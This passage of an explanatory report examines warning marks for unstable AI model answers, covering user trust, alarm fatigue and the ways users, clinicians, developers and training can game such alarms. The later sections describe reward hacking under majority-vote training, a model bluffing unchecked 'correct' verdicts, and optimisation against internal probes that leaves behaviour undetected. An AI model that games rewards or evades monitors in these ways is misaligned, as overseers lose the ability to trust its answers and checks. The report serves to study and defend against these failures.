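These figures treat the two mistakes as equally bad. The sensitive alarm's marks would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did at least 1.9 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, or at least 3.3 times as much with impersonal doubt. Dosing advice should easily meet that condition, but film recommendations would not. The estimates are rough because they come from only eight questions, and they leave out any benefit from users becoming more careful about answers without a mark.

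### Answers without a mark

Users might take the absence of a warning as a sign that an answer is right, and so become less careful about unmarked answers. Kim and colleagues' results offer a rough test of this. People who never saw a hedge accepted 67.0% of wrong answers. Among wrong answers without a hedge, the impersonal group accepted 67.2% and the first-person group only 56.4%. Seeing doubt on some answers may have made the first-person group more careful about the rest.

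This is reassuring but doesn't settle the question, because Kim and colleagues hedged half of the answers, while the sensitive alarm would mark 14% and the strict one 4%. When marks are rare, an answer without one may look normal and safe.

Other evidence suggests that apparent confidence makes people less careful. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had "double-checked". Some users could read an answer without a warning the same way, even though it comes with no statement of confidence.

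The absence of a mark from an instability alarm is very weak evidence that an answer is correct. In the worked example, 6.3% of all answers are wrong, compared with 4.3% of those the sensitive alarm leaves unmarked and 5.0% for the strict alarm.

Suppose users normally check 20% of answers but 40% of marked ones, and always find the error if there is one. With the sensitive alarm, they find about five more wrong answers per 1,000 turns, but they lose this gain if they check fewer than 6% of unmarked answers. With the strict alarm, they find about three more, and they lose the gain if they check fewer than 13.5% of unmarked answers. False reassurance can therefore cancel the strict alarm's gain more easily, because this alarm leaves more wrong answers unmarked.

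### What a mark could honestly say

"Low confidence" would be a poor label for an unstable answer, because a model can assign high confidence to an answer it would later reverse. The word "confidence" is also ambiguous. Some of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

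Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that each phrase had only about 25 judgements. Expressing doubt had a much weaker effect in Kim and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because participants saw a full answer with links after the opening phrase.

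"I'm not sure" is an effective warning, but an assistant can't honestly say it on the basis of an instability alarm. The alarm predicts that the answer would change, which is different from the assistant being unsure. First-person doubt also made Kim and colleagues' participants less willing to use the system, averaging 2.91 instead of 3.25 on a five-point scale.

"This answer may change if you ask again" describes the prediction more accurately, but "may" is true of almost any answer. "Will probably change" would be true only for the strict alarm, whose flags are right 76% of the time, compared with 32% for the sensitive one. The wording should also match the reversals that the alarm was trained to predict. If it was trained on challenges such as "You are wrong", the mark should read "if you question it" instead of "if you ask again".

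Users may not know how to interpret such a mark. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a user who trusted ChatGPT less because it did not answer simple questions consistently. But in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), showing people several answers at once had no significant effect on how trustworthy or reliable they found the model. Some people checked the answers against one another, and people did not always see disagreement as a bad sign. They may have valued the variety on subjective questions.

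The mark could also lead people to ask again and accept the second answer, which may be the wrong one. Suggesting a specific check alongside the mark, such as comparing the ingredients on both boxes of cold medicine, would reduce this risk. The settings page could include a note that answers without a mark can also be wrong.

A longer explanation of the uncertainty may not help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but explaining its uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

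The experiments by Kim, Warren, Villavicencio, Ibrahim and their colleagues tested statements about doubt, confidence or flattery. None tested a warning that an answer may change, so a developer would need to test that wording separately. The test should ask people what they think the warning means and include wrong answers that have no warning.

### Repeated warnings

Most of these experiments are too short to show alarm fatigue. Warren and colleagues' participants saw one screenshot and finished in about six and a half minutes. Kim and colleagues' participants saw at most four hedged answers in about 20 minutes. Someone who asks an assistant ten questions a day would see four marks in about three days with the sensitive alarm and in about ten days with the strict one. By comparison, the clinic study that looked for desensitisation followed each new reminder for at least six months.

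Participants were also answering questions that researchers had chosen, so they may have read the warnings more carefully, or cared less about getting the answer right, than someone at home asking about their own cold. A field study would capture more natural behaviour. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes warnings that appeared during participants' own chatbot conversations. One participant responded differently to warnings about an equipment fault than to warnings about a stock trade, so a person's response may depend on the subject.

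People may need feedback to learn how far to trust a warning. A developer could test this by adapting an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). In that experiment, an assistant argued for the correct answer in either all or none of four introductory questions, and only some participants, chosen at random, got feedback. The developer could show one group warnings that are usually right and another group warnings that are usually wrong, and give feedback to half of each group.

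Users can test an instability mark themselves by asking the question again, which is unusual for a warning. With the sensitive alarm, they would often get the same answer and might decide within a week that the mark is useless.

To measure fatigue, a developer could run the alarm for six months and hide a random tenth of each user's marks, except on questions where a missed warning could cause serious harm. Comparing how often users check answers with visible and hidden marks would show the mark's effect. If that effect shrank over the months while the alarm's precision stayed the same, users would be responding less to equally useful warnings. Comparing these users with a group that had no alarm would show whether they had started to check unmarked answers less often.

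## How users, developers and training can game an alarm

Gaming an alarm means changing how often it fires without making the answers more reliable. People can do this without intending to. A tired user, a clinician whose manager counts alarms and a developer with annoyed customers all have reasons to want fewer alarms. Training that rewards agreement can also reduce alarms as a side effect.

### Users who ask again until the mark disappears

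Suppose the assistant marks its yes about the two cold medicines. The user wants to take both and go to bed, so the easiest response is to regenerate or reword until an answer appears without a mark. If the alarm's sensitivity is s and its misses on different tries are independent, the chance that an unstable answer appears unmarked at least once in k tries is:

1 − s^k

The table gives this chance for the two invented alarms, along with the chance that an answer is unstable if the first unmarked version appears on a given try. The figures assume a 5% base rate of instability. For the sensitive alarm, each mark multiplies the odds of instability by 9 and an unmarked answer multiplies them by 0.11. For the strict alarm, the multipliers are 60 and 0.40.

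| Try | Unstable answers that have escaped by then, sensitive | Same, strict | Chance of instability if this is the first unmarked answer, sensitive | Same, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 40% | 0.6% | 2% |
| Second | 19% | 64% | 5% | 56% |
| Third | 27% | 78% | 32% | 99% |
| Fourth | 34% | 87% | 81% | over 99% |

With the sensitive alarm, an unmarked answer after one mark brings the chance of instability back to 5%, so a single retry is fair evidence that the mark was a false alarm. If a user needs four tries to get an unmarked answer, the screen looks the same, but the chance of instability is 81%. With the strict alarm, an answer is still more likely unstable than not even if the first retry is unmarked.

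The tries are rarely independent. A probe that reads the activations just before the reply gives almost the same score each time for the same message, so regenerating the reply wouldn't remove the mark, though rewording the message might. Repeated marks are also weaker evidence than the table suggests if the alarm tends to repeat its mistakes.

A retry is most useful when the user compares the answers. If the assistant says yes and then no, the user can see that the answer is unstable. Several matching answers suggest that the answer is stable, though not that it is right. A user who adds a relevant fact, such as a history of liver disease, has asked a different question, so getting a reply without an alarm doesn't count as evading the alarm.

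The claim that users would repeat a question until they got an unmarked answer is an inference. In the closest documented case, some emergency physicians in Seoul deleted an order after an alert and later entered it again, and the software logged the alert as heeded.

To limit this gaming, the assistant could treat all tries at a question as one case and show how the answers compare, such as "two of three answers were no". Keeping the mark after any flagged try would be worse, because the sensitive alarm would then mark 27% of stable questions after three tries. The test with randomly hidden marks, described earlier, could also reveal this kind of gaming. If users who see the marks regenerate answers more often but don't check sources more often, they are probably just clearing the marks.

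### Clinicians who satisfy the software

A professional may have to answer to a manager for alerts as well as to a patient. The best evidence on this comes from AI Consult, a Kenyan tool whose language model checks clinicians' notes during a visit. In the 2025 study, clinicians who could see its alerts had at least one part of the record marked red on its first check in 45% of visits at first, and later in 35%. The share stayed between 45% and 50% for clinicians whose alerts were hidden.

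Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. The steady rate in the comparison group supports this by making a change in patients or in the model an unlikely explanation. First red alerts about treatment fell by 10 to 15 percentage points. First red alerts about history-taking also fell, so the improvement did not come only from early alerts leading to better decisions later in the same visit.

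The clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid red alerts. AI Consult has access only to the record, so a sentence about an examination can prevent a red alert even if the examination wasn't thorough. Managers also gave clinicians a target to meet by ranking them on their share of visits with an unresolved red alert.

Physicians who reviewed the records found 32% fewer history-taking errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with alerts. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded records from the study, the reductions were 46.5% and 21.5%. Korom and colleagues suggest that this gap may reflect Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. After weeks of working to avoid one language model's alerts, clinicians may have written notes that another model graded more favorably.

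Longer notes alone can't explain the fall in red alerts. The median note grew from about 500 to 600 characters in the group with alerts, but it also grew from 400 to 490 in the other group, where the red rate didn't fall. The content of the notes could still have changed in ways that led the tool to give fewer red alerts.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Learning is a more convincing explanation for treatment, because a prescription is an action as well as a note, and the physicians found fewer wrong medicines in the group with alerts. For history-taking, better documentation is more convincing. We can't tell from the study how much of the ten-point fall came from each, and the lack of a clear benefit to patients is consistent with either.

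Some clinicians may have tried too hard to clear the tool's alerts. At the start of the study, the clinician at the 10th percentile left a red alert unresolved in 20% of visits. By the end, that had fallen to zero. Reviewers in the later trial judged a few of the red alerts unsafe or inappropriate, so a clinician who clears every alert has probably followed some bad advice or reworded some notes to clear an alert.

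Override reasons can have the same weakness. Poly and colleagues found that the most common reasons were "will monitor" and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. "Will monitor" is a promise that is easy to select and that the software can't verify at that moment. In at least five of their 23 studies, clinicians chose "other" and gave no explanation. These findings show that some reasons were careless, but not how many were false. Reviewers counted an override as appropriate if the reason was acceptable and the chart supported it, so the results don't separate bad decisions from badly explained ones. The Alabama physicians who admitted picking meaningless reasons provide more direct evidence.

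A hospital should check clinicians' behaviour against records they don't write themselves, such as laboratory results, pharmacy dispensing records or an observer's notes from a sample of visits. For an instability alarm, it should measure how often clinicians looked up the answer and how often their final decision was right. Ranking staff by how many flags they clear would encourage them to game the alarm.

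### Developers who adjust the threshold or the measure

Flags make an assistant look unreliable, so a developer has a commercial reason to show fewer of them. The simplest method is to raise the threshold. After moving from the sensitive to the strict setting, the developer could truthfully announce fewer and more accurate warnings. But unstable answers without a warning would rise from 5 to 20 per 1,000 turns. The AUROC would not change, because the probe would be the same.

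Raising an alarm's threshold isn't necessarily gaming. Penda Health, for example, had good reason to relax AI Consult's rule on missing patient history. Raising a threshold becomes gaming when the developer doesn't measure and disclose what the new threshold misses. Commercial pressure would lead a developer to hide these misses, though this is an inference.

Reporting the AUROC instead of results in use can hide just as much. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) built a probe that detects false factual claims by Google's Gemma 3 12B. Its AUROC was 0.94 in validation. In one test on newly generated answers at a fixed threshold, 85% of its alarms were right, but it caught only 56% of the false claims. The task was harder in use because the system had to locate the claims itself and the model had received further training. Prasad and colleagues published both results,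 but a company could truthfully quote only the 0.94 and leave its customers unaware that the monitor missed nearly half the false claims in that test.

To make this kind of gaming visible, a developer could regularly publish:

- the number of flags per 1,000 turns, by subject
- sensitivity and precision, measured on a random sample of live turns that includes unflagged ones
- the kinds of reversal it counted, such as changes after rewording or after a challenge
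- every change of threshold, with the number of unstable answers missed before and after
- the share of turns on which the alarm was switched off.

Outsiders could check some of this without access to the model's activations, as long as users can see the marks. If 5% of answers are unstable, an auditor who tests 4,000 questions will find about 200 unstable ones, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within about 7 percentage points. That would expose a developer who advertised 90%. To check silent rechecks or log entries, an auditor would need access to the developer's records.

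### Training that makes wrong answers stable

Training can remove instability without removing errors. Developers often reward a model for answers that a program or a person has verified, but verified answers take a lot of work to produce. An easier method is to sample several answers to a question, treat the most common one as correct and reward the samples that match it. This method rewards consistency even when the most common answer is wrong.

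Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, show how this settles a question. They trained small models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one option reached a probability of 95%. Their analysis treats the early part of training as a race between the two leading options. In simplified form:

chance that the runner-up wins = P(Z > (lead + spillover) / noise)

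Z is a random number from a standard bell curve, and the lead is the favourite's initial advantage. The spillover is how much updates to the other options change that advantage, and it can be negative. The noise comes from sampling only a few answers at each step. If the lead is half as large as the noise and there is no spillover, the runner-up wins 31% of the time. The formula does not depend on which option is right.

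In the sets of questions that Hwang and colleagues trained for 300 steps, no other option overtook the winner on any of 1,792 decided questions as training continued. Two runs on an evenly tied question would disagree half the time, but they disagree only about one time in ten once one option has a 95% probability. An instability alarm then has much less to detect, even if the wrong option won.

Suppose training makes all 50 unstable answers in the 1,000 invented turns stable, but half of them are still wrong. The assistant still gives 63 wrong answers, but its instability rate falls from 5% to zero. If the sensitive alarm still flags 10% of stable answers, it now catches about 6 of the wrong answers instead of 26.

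In extreme cases, the model's final answer is unrelated to the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that received full reward for answering "0" to two science problems, one about how to prepare a sugar solution and the other about the top speed of a wheel. The correct answers appeared in its working, but the sampled final answers all agreed on "0".

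Such training can look successful at first. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards derived from a model's own confidence or agreement, and performance consistently rose and then fell. These rewards strengthen the model's initial preferences, which helps if its confident answers tend to be right and fails badly if they don't. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), accuracy on new questions collapsed at about the time the agreement reward suddenly increased.

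The method can still be useful. He, Zuo and colleagues found that training on small sets of questions avoided the collapse, even when all the model's initial preferences were wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors from wrong votes share a pattern across a batch of questions. If they don't, they may largely cancel out. The paper describes when training without labels works as an open question. The clearest failures come from small models, so they don't show that leading assistants have this problem.

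A developer can check whether training has gamed the alarm by tracking agreement and accuracy on questions with known answers that are kept out of training. A rise in agreement without a matching rise in accuracy is a warning sign. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement rose much faster with majority-vote rewards than with correct labels, but accuracy did not improve to match. The developer should also count stable errors before and after training, because a fall in reversals alone doesn't show that the answers have improved.

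Outside evidence can prevent some of these errors. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the most common answer is wrong much more often on harder questions. Its method gives more weight to answers that an external tool has verified. For the cold remedy, the equivalent is to reward the model for agreeing with the product labels instead of with its own other answers.

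### Rewards for sounding settled

A model can also learn to give a firm verdict because nobody can check it. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give the example of a model that judges whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it has to supply an input that makes the program fail, which software can verify. Tests can't prove that a program is correct, so their experiment rewarded the answer "correct" without checking it.

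Let b be the payment for the unchecked verdict, r the payment for a valid example of a bug, and p the model's chance of finding one. On a buggy program, looking for the bug pays better on average when:

p × r > b

With p at 70% and both rewards equal to 1, saying "correct" always earns 1 and looking for the bug earns 0.7 on average. Training will therefore tend to favour the bluff. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, no run with p × r above b ended with the honest verdict nearly gone, although it became very rare early in some runs. Too large a reward for bugs also caused false alarms. When p × r was three times b, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

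Rewards for admitting ignorance have the same problem. An assistant that always says "I don't know" is perfectly stable but doesn't help users. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. A model that is right 70% of the time scores higher on average by answering only if λ is below 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. In two runs with λ at about 9, a small model stopped answering almost all of its mathematics problems.

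A model that nearly always gives the same verdict would rarely trigger an instability alarm, though Bottman and Oblomkov did not test one. They did test a probe that detects whether a conclusion follows from a set of logical rules. After training taught the model to bluff, the probe's AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99, but at its original threshold it misclassified 55% to 98% of the cases in which the conclusion did not follow. This is another reason to recheck the threshold after any training.

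### Internal signals as training rewards

A developer could go further and use a probe's score as the reward. Prasad and colleagues did this to reduce false statements. When their monitor flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes then scored each retraction or correction, and the training reward combined that score with ratings for clarity and relevance. The researchers had trained the probes on claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro checked with web search. The probes were about ninety times cheaper to run than Gemini with search.

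The full system reduced false claims by 58%, but most of this gain required the monitor to keep running after training and the system to choose the best of 32 attempted corrections:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims without help | 10 |
| Corrections in the text made the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections fixed or withdrew the flagged claims themselves | 13 |

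The side effects were mostly small. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it had not reduced its errors by saying less. With corrections inserted into the text, it made 59.1. Scores on standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on one broad set of exam questions. In rare cases, repeated or severe corrections caused the rest of an answer to degenerate. The evaluation used the same checker that had supplied the training labels, so the true gain may be smaller, although the researchers audited the checker's judgements by hand.

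In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used internal signals to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models kept their general abilities, and where the original probe became less reliable, fitting a new one mostly restored monitoring. However, optimising a model against a monitor can stop the monitor from detecting a behaviour without removing the behaviour itself.

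These results support rewarding a model for accuracy or for resisting unjustified pressure, but not for a low instability score, which it could get by repeating the same wrong answer about the two cold medicines. Developers should therefore keep the instability probe out of the reward and test the trained model by repeating, rewording and challenging questions with known answers.
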